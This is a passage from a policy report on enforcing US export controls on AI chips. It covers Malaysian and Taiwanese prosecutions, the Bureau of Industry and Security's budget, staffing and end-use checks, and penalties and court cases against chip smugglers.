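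Wei and the Aperia companies deny all the charges against them. *Nvidia chips case* (Alkhatib, 2026) quotes a statement in which their lawyers asked for "regulatory flux" to be considered in assessing the alleged offences and pointed out that the sales had to comply with several countries' rules. The US rules did change repeatedly in those years, and the group may be able to argue that it misunderstood its obligations and so was not dishonest. But the charges depend on whether an Aperia company was really going to use the servers, which changes in US regulations do not affect. The court had set pre-trial conferences for 14 August 2026, and prosecutors were still adding defendants three months after that date, more than twenty months after the first charges.

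### Malaysia's permit rule

Malaysia wrote a new rule instead of relying on a general offence. On 14 July 2025, the trade ministry's *Export, Transshipment and Transit of High-Performance AI Chips of US Origin* (2025) announced that every export, transshipment and transit of such chips would immediately require a Strategic Trade Permit. The announcement followed reports that Washington planned to block shipments of AI chips through Malaysia and Thailand, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Malaysia tightens rules on export of US AI chips* (2025).

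The directive behind the announcement is narrower. It uses section 12 of the Strategic Trade Act 2010, a catch-all provision for goods that are not on the country's list of strategic items. For a trader in Kuala Lumpur with servers to ship, it works as follows:

1. The trader checks whether the directive covers the goods. Its categories largely copy the American ones, including the thresholds for total processing performance (TPP), and extend to computers that contain the chips.
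2. He considers what the buyer will do with them. He has a duty to notify only if he knows, or has reasonable grounds to suspect, that the chips may serve a "restricted activity". The Act defines this as work on weapons of mass destruction and their delivery systems, or dealings with people who do such work.
3. If so, he sends an assessment form to the Strategic Trade Secretariat, part of the ministry, at least 30 days before the shipment.
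4. The secretariat decides whether he needs a permit. If he does, he applies for one and must wait for it before he ships the goods.

Baker McKenzie's *Malaysia introduces new export control directive for advanced AI chips* adds that a permit application must include a reexport licence from the country where the goods originated. Malaysia has therefore made US permission a condition of its own permit for US-origin chips. A trader who wants to send H200s to a Chinese weapons laboratory would have to show the secretariat a US licence, which BIS would almost certainly refuse to grant.

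But most smuggled chips probably go to commercial buyers. Suppose the trader sells 100 servers to a Chinese online retailer and has no reason to connect it with weapons. Rahmat Lim's *Malaysia implements export control measures on advanced AI chips* (2025) explains that, on a plain reading of the directive, he has no duty to notify anyone. He still breaks American law if he has no US licence, but he may not have broken the Malaysian directive. The ministry could argue that any large Chinese technology company gives an exporter grounds for suspicion, and it might demand notice in every case. Both law firms treated the question as open in 2025.

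This difference exists because the two systems have different purposes. Malaysia passed its Act to meet international commitments against the spread of weapons of mass destruction. The US controls also target China's civilian AI companies, and no international agreement obliges Malaysia to share that aim.

The directive is broader than the announcement in one respect, because it applies regardless of where a chip was made. Officials therefore do not have to decide whether an Nvidia chip fabricated in Taiwan counts as American.

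An individual who deliberately fails to give notice faces up to ten years in prison and a fine of up to 10 million ringgit. For a company, the fine can reach 20 million. Even an unintentional failure can bring five years in prison. But prosecutors must first show that the exporter had a duty to notify, which requires evidence about the buyer and about what the exporter had reason to suspect.

The ministry said the directive was meant to close gaps while it reviewed whether to add the chips to its Strategic Items List. Every export of a listed item needs a permit, regardless of what the exporter knows about how it will be used. Listing the chips would therefore bring the rule roughly into line with what the ministry had announced.

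The two seizures by Malaysian customs in June and October 2026 are better evidence of enforcement than the wording of the directive. In both cases the shippers had declared the AI servers as something else, which gives customs officers a reason to stop a shipment without proving anything about weapons. A trader who openly declared AI servers for a Shenzhen retailer might have had a better defence under Malaysian law, though he would also have created a record for US investigators.

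In November 2026, Malaysia opened an investigation into whether a Megaspeed subsidiary had sent imported AI hardware on to other countries, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*.

### The Keelung indictment in Taiwan

Taiwan makes most of the chips in question and has its own export controls, but its trade law gives prosecutors little basis for criminal charges. Discussing an earlier smuggling case in March 2026, Lai Chung-chiang, head of the campaign group Taiwan Economic Democracy Union, said the government had not made China a restricted destination for high-end chips (Taipei Times, 2026). The only restricted destinations the newspaper names are Iran, Iraq, North Korea, Sudan and Syria. Lai said that under the Foreign Trade Act, suspects who shipped such chips to China had committed no crime and would only have to pay a fine.

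Prosecutors in Keelung, a port city near Taipei, found another way to bring criminal charges. In May 2026 they had three men detained on suspicion of forgery and other crimes over servers sent to Hong Kong. On 24 August they charged nine people, eight of them with breach of trust and document forgery over 130 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips. The ninth faces charges in a related case about money taken from a distributor (Stan, 2026, *Nine charged in Taiwan over 130 Nvidia B300 servers bound for China*). In that case prosecutors used the Securities and Exchange Act, according to SETN's *輝達資深經理、美超微內鬼助攻！非法轉賣B300伺服器到中國起訴9人* (2026).

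The breach of trust charge rests on rules that Nvidia and Super Micro had set for their customers. Buyers of B300 servers had to be on an Nvidia whitelist and could not resell the servers. For orders of eight or more, company staff had to inspect the site in person. *搭載輝達晶片伺服器銷中獲利逾6億 台灣分公司經理等8人起訴* (王, 2026), a report for Taiwan's Central News Agency, describes in detail how the defendants allegedly got round these rules.

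In February 2025, a server sales company called Flying Tiger Technology took control of a company in Japan to make the exports harder to trace, and got onto the whitelist. That July, with a customer waiting, the participants planned the exports. They claimed that the 130 servers would go into a Taiwanese data centre, although they knew it had too little electricity and bandwidth to run that many. An Nvidia manager surnamed Chang emailed his superiors that he had completed the check and asked them to approve the order. Super Micro then agreed to sell the servers.

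Chang also allegedly hid that Flying Tiger could not afford the servers and that the money came from Chinese companies, facts that should have stopped the sale. Prosecutors call him the central figure. He is the first Nvidia employee known to have been indicted over illegal exports, according to China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026), which relays a Financial Times report.

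Oversight by a colleague can give little protection against smuggling. While the second batch was being delivered, a manager at Super Micro's Taiwan subsidiary worked out that a colleague's order was going to China. He told the colleague he knew, and the colleague agreed to give him a share of the profit.

According to the Associated Press, 74 servers allegedly reached China, 50 of them through Indonesia, 16 directly and eight through Japan and Hong Kong. Taiwanese customs stopped the remaining 56, whose papers gave Japan as the destination. Flying Tiger's alleged profit was $21.2 million, or about $287,000 for each server that got through, which helps explain how the people involved could afford to pay off a colleague who had found them out.

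Prosecutors are seeking the maximum sentence of five years for Chang and three others, and leniency for two men who confessed to taking money from the distributor. The person in charge of Flying Tiger is still wanted. According to Focus Taiwan, he is not the company's president, who has the same surname and is among those charged. Super Micro said its cooperation with the authorities led to the arrests of its two former employees, and Nvidia said it would work with the authorities to resolve the allegations.

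Breach of trust covers a case that Singapore's fraud charge handles badly, where the supplier's own staff take part. The employer is the victim, and the employee's knowledge strengthens the case. But the charge works only because Nvidia and Super Micro had strict rules for staff to break. If a small reseller had no whitelist and no ban on resale, its managers could send the same servers to China without breaching anyone's trust. Forgery might still apply if they falsified the customs papers, but if the declaration was accurate, prosecutors would have only the Foreign Trade Act, under which the penalty would be a fine if Lai is right.

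Taiwan could remove most of this difficulty by adding China to the restricted destinations for advanced chips. The offence would then concern the shipment itself, so prosecutors would no longer need to show that a company was harmed. The restriction would also cover a lot of lawful trade unless the government set the threshold carefully.

### What these governments stand to gain or lose

Malaysia has a large stake in staying on good terms with Washington because its data centre industry has become a major one and depends on American chips. Soon after the arrests in Singapore, Malaysia's trade minister, Zafrul Aziz, told the Financial Times that US officials wanted close monitoring of every shipment of high-end Nvidia chips into his country. The government was setting up a task force to tighten rules for data centres, which had attracted more than $25 billion of investment in 18 months, according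 to The Decoder's *US aims to stop Nvidia chip smuggling to China*. In its July 2025 announcement, the ministry warned companies to respect international obligations to avoid "secondary sanctions", penalties that one country imposes on foreign firms for dealing with its targets.

Singapore has fewer data centres to protect, but it promotes itself as a safe place to do business. Tan told parliament that secure access to leading technology was in the national interest. He also said Nvidia products physically delivered to Singapore accounted for less than 1 percent of the company's revenue, which suggests that the government was as concerned about the country's reputation as about its chip supply.

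Neither Malaysia nor Singapore wants to appear to be enforcing American policy against China. The Malaysian announcement does not mention China. The Singapore police statement of July 2026 mentions neither China nor export controls, and describes the case as a matter of dishonest business and the country's standing as a financial centre. Prosecuting lies to suppliers also lets Singapore respond to American pressure without accepting that US export rules bind companies on its territory.

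Washington can expect only limited help from fraud investigations. Police will pursue a company that lied to Dell, but they have much less reason to pursue one that told the truth and then sold to a Chinese buyer in breach of US rules.

Taiwan's government has its own security interest in keeping advanced computing power from China's military. But Taiwan's economy depends on Nvidia and its server makers, which makes prosecuting their employees awkward. In November 2026 the foreign press reported that Nvidia had privately raised its concerns with Taiwanese officials and asked for help. The Keelung prosecutors said they knew nothing about it, according to SETN's *高階AI晶片外流中國！台籍資深經理被收押 輝達被爆曾求助台灣官員* (2026). They had already charged Chang in August and asked for the maximum sentence.

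The US rule of November 2026 included Singapore and Malaysia in its list of five countries despite their efforts. Singapore's charges against Shi and Malaysia's investigation into the Megaspeed subsidiary both became public in the week before the rule took effect. The Megaspeed scandal, also in the news then, may explain the timing better than the rule does.

The listing could make these governments more or less willing to help. A country that faces the same licence requirement whether or not it prosecutes smugglers has less reason to spend police time on them. But Washington has threatened worse treatment for governments that tolerate evasion, and a record of convictions would be the obvious argument for coming off the list. The exemption for American-owned buyers reduces the effect on Malaysia, but it does not cover the country's locally owned operators.

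Taiwan and Japan are not on the list, even though the Keelung defendants allegedly bought their servers in Taiwan and set up a front company in Japan. The rule would still affect that scheme, since 50 of the 74 servers went through Indonesia, and sending them there now generally requires a US licence. Smugglers could avoid this by sending everything through Japan. Enforcement would then depend more on Taiwanese customs, who caught the 56 servers declared for Japan.

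Indonesia, Thailand, Vietnam and India have so far been mainly transit points for goods or paperwork, as with the two Thai companies in the Georgia case and the small shipments that C4ADS traced through Vietnam and India. Investigators in other countries discovered these routes, but their powers end at their own borders. A Keelung prosecutor can establish that 50 servers went to Indonesia, but only the Indonesian authorities can search the warehouse where they were repacked.

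The transit countries can do even less about rented computing power. Malaysia's directive covers exports, transshipment and transit, so it does not apply to a server that stays in Johor while engineers in Shenzhen use it. Chinese customers also help to pay for the data centres that Malaysia wants to attract. Singapore could bring a fraud charge if an operator had lied to its supplier about who would use the machines, but not if it had said openly that it would rent them to Chinese companies. That leaves such rentals to BIS and its November rule.

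## The staff and budget of the Bureau of Industry and Security

Congress gave BIS $235 million for fiscal year 2026 (October 2025 to September 2026). The Super Micro defendants allegedly sent servers worth more than twice that amount to China in a few weeks of 2025. The budget also has to cover work unrelated to AI chips. BIS controls exports of a wide range of goods with both civilian and military uses, along with satellite equipment and some firearms, and carries out the investigations behind President Trump's tariffs on steel, cars and other imports.

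### Money and positions since 2013

| Fiscal year | Budget | In 2024 dollars | Funded positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | $94 million | $125 million | 403 |
| 2024 | $191 million | $191 million | 585 |
| 2026, requested | $303 million | $286 million | 830 |
| 2026, enacted | $235 million | $222 million | about 630 |
| 2027, requested | $450 million | $412 million | 1,077 |

The figures for 2013 and 2024 come from GAO and show growth of 104 percent, or 52 percent after adjusting for inflation. Later figures are converted to 2024 dollars at an assumed inflation rate of 3 percent a year. The estimate of 630 positions for 2026 is the new total of 1,077 minus the positions that BIS asked to add in 2027. A funded position is a job that BIS has the money to fill, whether or not anyone holds it.

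Much of the growth up to 2024 had little to do with exports. Of the 182 positions that BIS gained, 104 went to a new office that protects American communications and computer supply chains from foreign adversaries, for instance by keeping Chinese software out of cars. Export Enforcement grew from 171 positions to 247. Export Administration, which handles licences, gained one position, for a total of 218, although it processed 37,943 licence applications in 2023, up from 24,782 ten years earlier.

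About 60 percent of the new money arrived in 2022 and 2023. BIS spent it mainly on the new office and on controls against Russia after the invasion of Ukraine. The budget then stayed at $191 million in 2024 and 2025, so it lost value to inflation. Epoch AI estimates that chip smuggling grew by about two thirds over the same period.

On 24 March 2025 the White House budget office withheld $20 million that Congress had labelled as emergency funding for BIS, 10.5 percent of the agency's budget. According to Washington Trade & Tariff Letter's *BIS Budget Cuts Draw Further Fire*, published on 2 April 2025, the senior Republican and the senior Democrat on the Senate Appropriations Committee jointly challenged the decision. Rosa DeLauro, the senior Democrat on the House committee, argued that by law a president must accept either all of the emergency money in an act or none of it. In May the administration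 asked Congress to increase the BIS budget to $303 million.

### What Congress did with the requests

The 2026 budget request would have added $112 million, including $106 million for enforcement. Kessler, the head of BIS, defended it to a House subcommittee in June 2025 as a matter of national security in the AI race (Axios, *BIS head defends budget hike request*, 2025). A month later, the House Appropriations Committee released a bill with the full amount (Export Compliance Daily, *House Funding Bill Backs Big Budget Boost for BIS*, 2025). The final law provided $235 million, according to the trade lawyer Torres (2026), so BIS received only $44 million of the requested increase. Trump signed the law on 23 January 2026, almost four months into the fiscal year (House Appropriations Committee, *Advancing American Strength*, 2026).

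The administration requested another increase for 2027. The request includes 290 more enforcement agents, 57 people to develop leads and prosecute cases, 38 engineers, and 40 more export control officers abroad, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Looks to Significantly Expand Enforcement in FY 2027* (2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told House appropriators that fines would cover the cost of the agents (Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026)).

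Published figures differ on how much of the $450 million is for enforcement. In *FY27 BIS Budget*, his July testimony to the House Foreign Affairs Committee, Kessler (2026) put enforcement at $301 million, up from $122 million, with 669 positions, up from 299. Torres gives about $255 million. She may have counted only the enforcement spending that BIS classifies as defence-related, which made up a similar proportion of the 2026 request ($158 million out of $192 million). Kessler's figure fits the rest of the request better, because his increases for enforcement, licensing and tariff investigations add up to about $211 million, close to the total increase of $215 million.

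Both appropriations committees have supported most of this, but Congress had not enacted a full-year budget for 2027 by 3 December 2026. The House committee approved its bill on 13 May by 32 votes to 28 (House Appropriations Committee, *Committee Approves FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act*, 2026). The bill also funds other departments and agencies, so the narrow margin is weak evidence about support for BIS. The bill (House Appropriations Committee, *H.R. 8845*, 2026) gives BIS the full $450 million. A 12 November draft by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) gives it $414.2 million. By Kessler's figures, each new enforcement position costs about $484,000, including equipment and other expenses. If the whole difference between the bills came out of enforcement, BIS could add about 74 fewer positions than it wants.

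Until Congress agrees on full-year funding, BIS has to operate under a stopgap law, which generally keeps agencies at their existing level of funding. The current one runs out on 11 December (Roll Call, *Funding extension clears House, avoiding shutdown threat*, 2026). Another stopgap is likely. *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (Trapnell, 2026) quotes Mike Rounds, a Republican senator on the Appropriations Committee, who had heard nobody talk about finishing the full-year bills and expected an extension into February or March. The administration has reportedly suggested 31 March.

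On 3 December the Senate majority leader, John Thune, took a procedural step towards passing a stopgap funding bill together with the annual defence policy bill (Rosenberg and Rainey, 2026, *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military*). A stopgap can include exceptions that give particular programmes more money, but the ones Trapnell names are for defence and fighting wildfires, not for BIS.

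An extension into February or March would leave the decision to a new Congress, in which Democrats will control the House. That need not hurt BIS, because senior Democrats protested when the White House withheld its money in 2025. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, addressed its appeal for the 2027 increase to the leaders of both parties on both committees (ARI 2026). The experience of 2026 is more worrying for BIS, because a House committee backed the full request then too.

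A late budget would also be hard to spend well. If Congress enacted the Senate's figure at the end of March, BIS would have spent about $118 million in the first half of the fiscal year and have nearly $300 million for the second. Both bills let BIS keep some of the money beyond the fiscal year ($94 million in the Senate's version and $180 million in the House's), so it would lose time but not most of the money.

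### Agents and their cases

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had about 150 criminal investigators when it made its budget request for 2026. Its *Fiscal Year 2026 President's Budget Request* lists them in Washington, nine field offices, a few smaller offices and the premises of other agencies. One of the smaller offices was in Houston, where prosecutors brought two of the largest chip cases. In Tampa, BIS agents worked from the local FBI office.

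The request gives an average of 23 cases per agent in one passage, and 26 cases and 19 further leads in another. Agents at the FBI and Homeland Security Investigations who work on similar export cases typically have 6 to 10. An agent with 23 cases and 1,800 working hours a year has 78 hours, or about two weeks, for each case. That may be enough to interview a seller and go through some bank records, but it would cover only a small part of an undercover operation like the one in New Jersey.

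These figures come from an agency that was asking for money, and "case" has no standard definition. A BIS agent may have many small cases open while an FBI agent works on a few large conspiracies. Even so, a two- to fourfold difference is hard to explain by counting alone. Kessler told Congress in July 2026 that his enforcement staff were still "spread too thin" and that the unit should be "orders of magnitude larger", which taken literally would mean tens of thousands of people.

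BIS calculated in 2025 that 193 more agents would reduce the average to between 6 and 10 cases. The arithmetic reaches only the top of that range:

150 agents × 23 cases = 3,450 cases

3,450 cases ÷ 343 agents ≈ 10 cases each

It also assumes that the total number of cases would stay the same. More agents would find more violations, and many remain to be found if Epoch AI is right that only about a quarter of diverted chips are detected. The caseload could stay high even as enforcement improved, so it is a poor measure of whether new funding is effective.

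Most of the agents' cases are smaller than an AI chip case. In fiscal 2024 BIS detained goods more than 700 times, worth about $313 million in total. The servers and baseboards it detained in New Jersey the following May were worth almost a tenth of that. Assigning agents by the value of the goods would move many of them to AI chips, but some cheap items also matter a great deal, such as electronic parts for Russian missiles.

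Investigators also need engineers to determine whether goods required a licence. Agents use these determinations to obtain warrants, and prosecutors use them to file charges. BIS processed 3,411 licence determinations in 2023, or roughly 100 for each of the 33 technical staff it had for this work in 2025. The determination is easy for an H100 sent to Shenzhen, but harder for a Blackwell sent to a Chinese-owned company in Malaysia in 2025, because what the rules required that year is disputed.

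BIS's 2026 request would have raised the number of agents each engineer served from four or five to six or seven, although BIS said that 19 more technical staff would keep pace with the 193 agents it wanted. The 2027 request has nearly eight new agents for each new engineer. Unless the engineers work faster, some of the new agents will spend time waiting for them.

### Officers abroad and the checks they make

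In 2025 BIS had 12 export control officers abroad, in Beijing, Hong Kong, New Delhi, Singapore, Frankfurt, Istanbul, Dubai, Ottawa, Helsinki and Taipei. At least eight of these ten cities had only one officer. Singapore, the only post in Southeast Asia, probably had one, who would presumably also have had to cover Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, where several of the alleged smuggling routes ran. BIS had no post in South America, although it has since put Brazil on its list of countries with a high risk of diversion.

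According to Kessler, BIS had 25 enforcement officials stationed overseas by July 2026, and the new budget would increase that number to 65. His testimony does not break down either number by country. BIS had received its 2026 money only six months earlier, so some of the 25 may have been unfilled positions.

BIS made 1,033 end-use checks in fiscal 2013 and 1,509 in 2023, according to GAO. The following year it made just over 1,440, in 60 countries. Checks rose by 46 percent from 2013 to 2023 and enforcement positions by 44 percent from 2013 to 2024, so the agency apparently found no way to inspect many more places without adding staff.

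If the 12 officers had made all the checks in 2024, each would have made 120, or about one every two working days. The actual average was lower because agents based in the United States travelled to countries without an officer to make some of the checks. Checking a suspicious purchase of AI servers requires examining leases, electricity supply and customer contracts, and an officer who makes a check every two working days has little time for that.

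The checks also cover all kinds of controlled products. In 2023, BIS processed about 25 licence applications for each check it made. Many exports need no application, and until November 2026 these included, in practice, most AI chips going to locally owned buyers in Southeast Asia.

There seems to be no public count of the foreign sites that hold advanced AI chips, so nobody outside the government can calculate what share of them BIS has inspected. The number of sites matters more than the number of chips, because an officer can test a large data centre by taking a sample. Suppose an operator has bought 1,000 servers and secretly sent 100 of them to China. The officer picks 30 serial numbers at random from the delivery records and asks to see each of those machines running. The probability that at least one is missing is about

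1 − 0.9³⁰ ≈ 96%

The officer would need roughly the same sample for 10,000 servers if a tenth of them were missing. The method fails if the operator chooses the sample.

As an illustration, if Southeast Asia had 150 large sites and BIS wanted to visit each twice a year, it would need to make 300 checks a year, which is the work of two or three officers at the 2024 pace. Even if each visit took three times as long as usual, eight officers could manage it. BIS could do that now if it gave AI chips priority over other goods.

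Finding the remaining chips would be harder. BIS often does not know about a smuggler's warehouse or shell company until a seller or an informant reports it, and a shell company can close after one order. More officers would help only if they knew where to look, so the 57 positions for developing leads and prosecuting cases may matter as much as the 40 new officers.

With 65 officials abroad, BIS could make about 7,800 checks a year at the old pace, or keep to about 1,440 and spend five times as long on each. Longer visits seem the better use of the money because labels and boxes are easy to fake.

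### What more money would not quickly fix

At the end of fiscal 2024, 52 of BIS's 585 positions, or about 9 percent, were vacant, and the vacancies were spread evenly across its offices. In 2022 Congress gave BIS an extra $22 million because of the war in Ukraine, and the agency used some of it to create 57 temporary positions. Over the next two years, it moved the employees in 56 of those positions into permanent ones that were already vacant, so the increase helped fill existing vacancies as well as expand the staff.

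GAO did not measure how long BIS takes to hire someone or how many employees leave each year, but it did find one effect of departures. In 2016, BIS calculated how long its main tasks took and recommended how its staff should grow between 2018 and 2022. GAO found no mention of this plan in the budget requests for those years, and officials could not explain what had happened to it because the employees who had worked on it had left.

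BIS has not made a comprehensive long-term plan since. It decides each year how many staff to request, and officials told GAO that "volatility in the fiscal environment" discouraged them from planning further ahead. Their concern is reasonable, given that the White House withheld a tenth of the budget partway through 2025. But BIS also could not show how it arrived at its annual requests. It told GAO that it had used a staffing model for an assessment in March 2024, but the material it then supplied did not include the model.

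It is difficult to judge whether 290 more agents is the right number. In 2025 BIS said 193 more agents would bring its caseload into line with the FBI's. Congress then funded about 52 more enforcement positions of all kinds, and a year later BIS asked for 290 agents on top of those. The number of cases may have grown, or the first request may have been too low. A long-term plan would help Congress tell which explanation is right, and Commerce accepted GAO's recommendation to write one.

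Old and separate computer systems slow down licensing. BIS processes applications in an unclassified system, but sends them to the Defense, Energy and State Departments through a classified one that belongs to the Defense Department. BIS's reports on whether a foreign company is genuine are on a classified website, which few officials in the other departments can open. According to GAO, Energy Department staff do not always know that such a report exists. Officials have sometimes recommended refusing an application to start the formal dispute process, because BIS shares more information at that stage. This takes up everyone's time, including the applicant's.

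A reviewer deciding whether to let a little-known Malaysian company buy 2,000 chips needs that kind of report. In its 2025 budget request, BIS asked for $3.5 million to begin modernising its systems, much less than the increases it now wants for agents. BIS officials told GAO that the Defense Department would be responsible for improving its own system, so a larger BIS budget would solve only part of the problem.

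Investigators also have difficulty getting intelligence. The ten or so intelligence specialists that Chung proposed would cost less than $5 million a year, based on the average cost of a new enforcement position. That would be cheap if they could direct 150 agents to the most important cases. However, they would need access to other agencies' intelligence, which Congress cannot provide just by funding their salaries.

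The 2027 request would do much less for licensing. Sheppard Mullin's *More Guards, No Guides* describes the increase as almost entirely for enforcement. Export Administration would gain 38 technical positions, but Kessler said they would support enforcement. The November 2026 rule gives licensing officers more applications to review. Export Administration also conducts the tariff investigations, for which BIS requested another $20 million and 40 positions.

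Slow licensing can indirectly weaken the controls. An honest Malaysian data-centre company that waits months for an answer will complain to its government and its American supplier, and both will press Washington to approve sales faster or relax the rule. Officials short of time may also check each buyer less carefully, making a false lease or a front company more likely to get through.

Sellers may also be getting less help. Government training and outreach on export controls have slowed, according to *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* (2026), an analysis by CSIS, a Washington research institute. A seller who misunderstands the changing rules can let through a shipment that agents would then have to trace.

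### When new agents could make a difference

BIS's hiring plans for 2026 were optimistic. The agency expected 226 new enforcement positions to provide the equivalent of 176 full-time employees in their first year. The average recruit would have had to start less than three months into the fiscal year, but the money came almost four months in.

As a rough estimate, most recruits funded by the 2027 request would begin work between January and September 2028. This assumes that Congress passes a full-year budget at the end of March 2027, that BIS then takes six to twelve months to select recruits and obtain their security clearances, and that training takes another four to six months. A hiring freeze or a smaller budget would delay the recruits further.

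Cases also take months to build. In the Houston case, about six months passed between the detention of the New Jersey shipment and the first charges. In the Super Micro case, it took about ten months to get from the alleged shipments to the indictment. New agents would therefore be unlikely to produce many charges before the second half of 2028, and most resulting convictions would come in 2029 or later. They could detain goods sooner, which matters more for keeping chips out of China.

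The enforcement positions that Congress funded in January 2026 should have an effect earlier, because on the same assumptions the people hired for them would start work between November 2026 and July 2027. BIS could also recruit experienced investigators from other agencies, who need less training, or send some of its current agents to Southeast Asia. But each agent who moves to Singapore would leave about 23 cases to colleagues who already have about as many.

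Rapid growth would further strain the present staff. If enforcement expanded from 299 positions to 669, more than half of its staff would be new, and the existing agents would have to train and supervise them while continuing their own investigations. BIS might well complete fewer cases in the first year of the expansion than it does now.

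## Penalties and whether they deter

Under the Export Control Reform Act, a person who wilfully ships advanced AI chips to China without a licence faces up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million per violation. Prosecutors often add charges such as smuggling, which carries up to 10 years, and money laundering, which carries up to 20. A court can also base a fine on the money involved. Hao Global, the Houston company that pleaded guilty in 2025, could have to pay up to twice its gross gain, according to Axios' *DOJ* (2025).

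In an administrative case, where BIS does not have to prove intent, the Act limits the fine to $300,000 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. Inflation adjustments had raised the fixed amount to about $374,000 by 2025. A single modern server with eight AI chips costs about that much, so for chip sales the limit is nearly always twice the transaction's value. BIS can also bar a company from taking part in US exports, which would hurt a server maker that depends on Nvidia far more than most fines.

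CSIS expects that bills now before Congress could raise the fines further. BIS generally has five years from a violation to seek a civil penalty, and David Peters, its head of enforcement, has told Congress he supports a longer limit, according to Mondaq's *BIS Budget Request FY2027*.

### What companies have paid

In March 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick promised much larger fines for export violations and said that Washington would write export control commitments into trade deals, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Expect 'Dramatic Increase' in Export Penalties, Commerce Secretary Says* (2025). These are among the largest settlements since then:

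| Company | Date | Penalty | Goods and recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applied Materials | February 2026 | About $252 million | Chipmaking equipment for SMIC, a Chinese foundry |
| Cadence Design Systems | July 2025 | More than $140 million, including about $95 million to BIS | Chip-design tools for a Chinese military university |
| Bosch | June 2026 | $36 million | Sensors and software for Huawei |

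None of the three concerned AI chips. Applied Materials paid about as much as the hard drive maker Seagate, which agreed in 2023 to pay BIS $300 million over sales to Huawei. Fines under Lutnick have therefore been high but not unprecedented.

The Applied Materials penalty was twice the value of the equipment, the most the law allows. Bosch's foreign subsidiaries had sold Huawei more than $70 million worth of goods, according to The Munich Eye's *Bosch Agrees to Pay $36 Million Fine in US*, so its $36 million fine was about half their value and roughly a quarter of the maximum. Bosch also became the first company to avoid criminal prosecution under a new Justice Department policy that rewards cooperation (Law360's *Bosch Receives First DOJ Declination Under New Policy*). Extreme Networks, which makes networking equipment, later reached a "near-miss" agreement under the department's corporate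 enforcement policy over sales to a Russian weapons manufacturer, according to MLex's *Extreme Networks gets first US 'near-miss' deal in illicit Russia exports case*.

A good argument for such discounts is that they encourage companies to report violations. A server maker that discovers a diverted order may be the only party outside the scheme that knows about it, and it has little reason to tell BIS if doing so will cost it twice the value of the sale. But a company that can count on a discount also has less to fear from careless screening. One trade specialist quoted by Kharon, which sells screening data, doubted that big companies would pay much attention to small penalties.

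The Bosch case also shows why Peters wants more time. Evertiq's *Bosch to pay $36 million penalty for unlicensed shipments to Huawei* (2026) reports that the shipments ran from September 2020 to September 2024, so the earliest were nearly six years old when the company settled. Under a five-year limit, BIS may be unable to penalize the oldest shipments unless the company agrees to extend the deadline.

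TSMC might have to pay $1 billion or more over products, possibly AI chips, that reached a Chinese company on the Entity List, according to a 2025 Reuters report cited in the Export Compliance Training Institute's *Clarity Amid Trade Compliance Confusion*. A $1 billion penalty would be about four times what Applied Materials paid. It would also give other foundries a strong reason to find out who is really behind an order, which TSMC failed to do in the Huawei case.

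### The AI chip prosecutions so far

In cases over AI chips, prosecutors have criminally charged small trading companies and individuals, not the large manufacturers that supplied them. The dates below are when prosecutors allege the conduct took place.

| Case | Conduct | Charged | Plea, sentence, forfeiture or ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles (ALX Solutions) | October 2022 to July 2025 | August 2025 | Possibly one prison sentence, June 2026 |
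| Tampa (Janford Realtor) | September 2023 to November 2025 | November 2025 | Government seeks forfeiture of 50 H200s |
| Houston (Hao Global) | October 2024 to May 2025 | By October 2025 | Hsu and his company pleaded guilty; his sentencing was set for 18 February 2026, result not known |
| Houston (Gong and Yuan) | From November 2023 | November and December 2025 | Both pleaded not guilty; judge postponed the trial in June 2026 |
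| Georgia (Thai buyers) | From October 2023 | March 2026 | Not known |
| New York (Super Micro) | From about October 2023 | March 2026 | Sun pleaded guilty, sentencing due 8 September 2027; Liaw pleaded not guilty; Chang at large |

In October 2026, agents arrested the head of a California company in connection with $300 million worth of Nvidia servers that allegedly went to China through Malaysia and Singapore (Uko, 2026, *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison*). Dennis (2026), in *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China*, identifies the company as Earthmade Computer and its head as Greg Lui.

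Known punishments have been well below the maximum. On 12 June 2026 a federal court in California sentenced a Chinese national to a year and a day for conspiring to export AI chips to China (Clough 2026, *Chinese National Gets 1 Year In AI Chip Export Scheme*). Clough does not name the defendant, who may be one of the two Chinese nationals charged in the same district in the ALX case. Each of them faced up to 20 years, according to the Department of Justice's *Two Chinese Nationals Arrested*. Federal inmates can earn time off for good conduct only on sentences longer than a year, so the extra day makes this defendant eligible, and with full credit the sentence would last about ten months.

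In five of the six cases in the table, the alleged conduct began at least two years before the charges, and trials add more time. Sun's sentencing will come about 28 months after the largest alleged shipments in the Super Micro case. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) reports that his plea agreement requires him to testify if prosecutors ask and that two of his bank accounts are frozen. It gives Liaw's next court date as 3 May 2027, later than the March trial date reported earlier. By then, someone who bought servers in the spring of 2025 will have used them for two years.

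### The Houston trial and the White House records

The trial of Gong and Yuan was due to start on 15 June 2026. Hours after the Justice Department publicised the charges, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell H200s to approved customers in China, which complicated the trial. Defence lawyers argued that records of Trump's discussions with Nvidia and China might help to prove their client's innocence.

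Prosecutors answered that the shipments were unlicensed when they took place in 2025. That seems legally correct, since a later policy change does not make an earlier export lawful. But prosecutors must also convince a jury that the defendants knew they were breaking the law, and uncertainty about what the government wanted could help the defence.

In early June, Judge Kenneth Hoyt ordered prosecutors to hand over unpublished White House material, reasoning that the president and the Justice Department "together" make up the branch of government that prosecutes. He had indicated that he could dismiss the case if prosecutors refused. The department replied that the communications were privileged. In Bloomberg Tax's *Trump's China-Nvidia Dealing Threatens DOJ Chip Smuggling Trial* (2026), Liz Cannon, who used to supervise such cases at the department, suggested that prosecutors call a Commerce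 licensing officer to explain that Trump's remarks had not changed the rules in force at the time.

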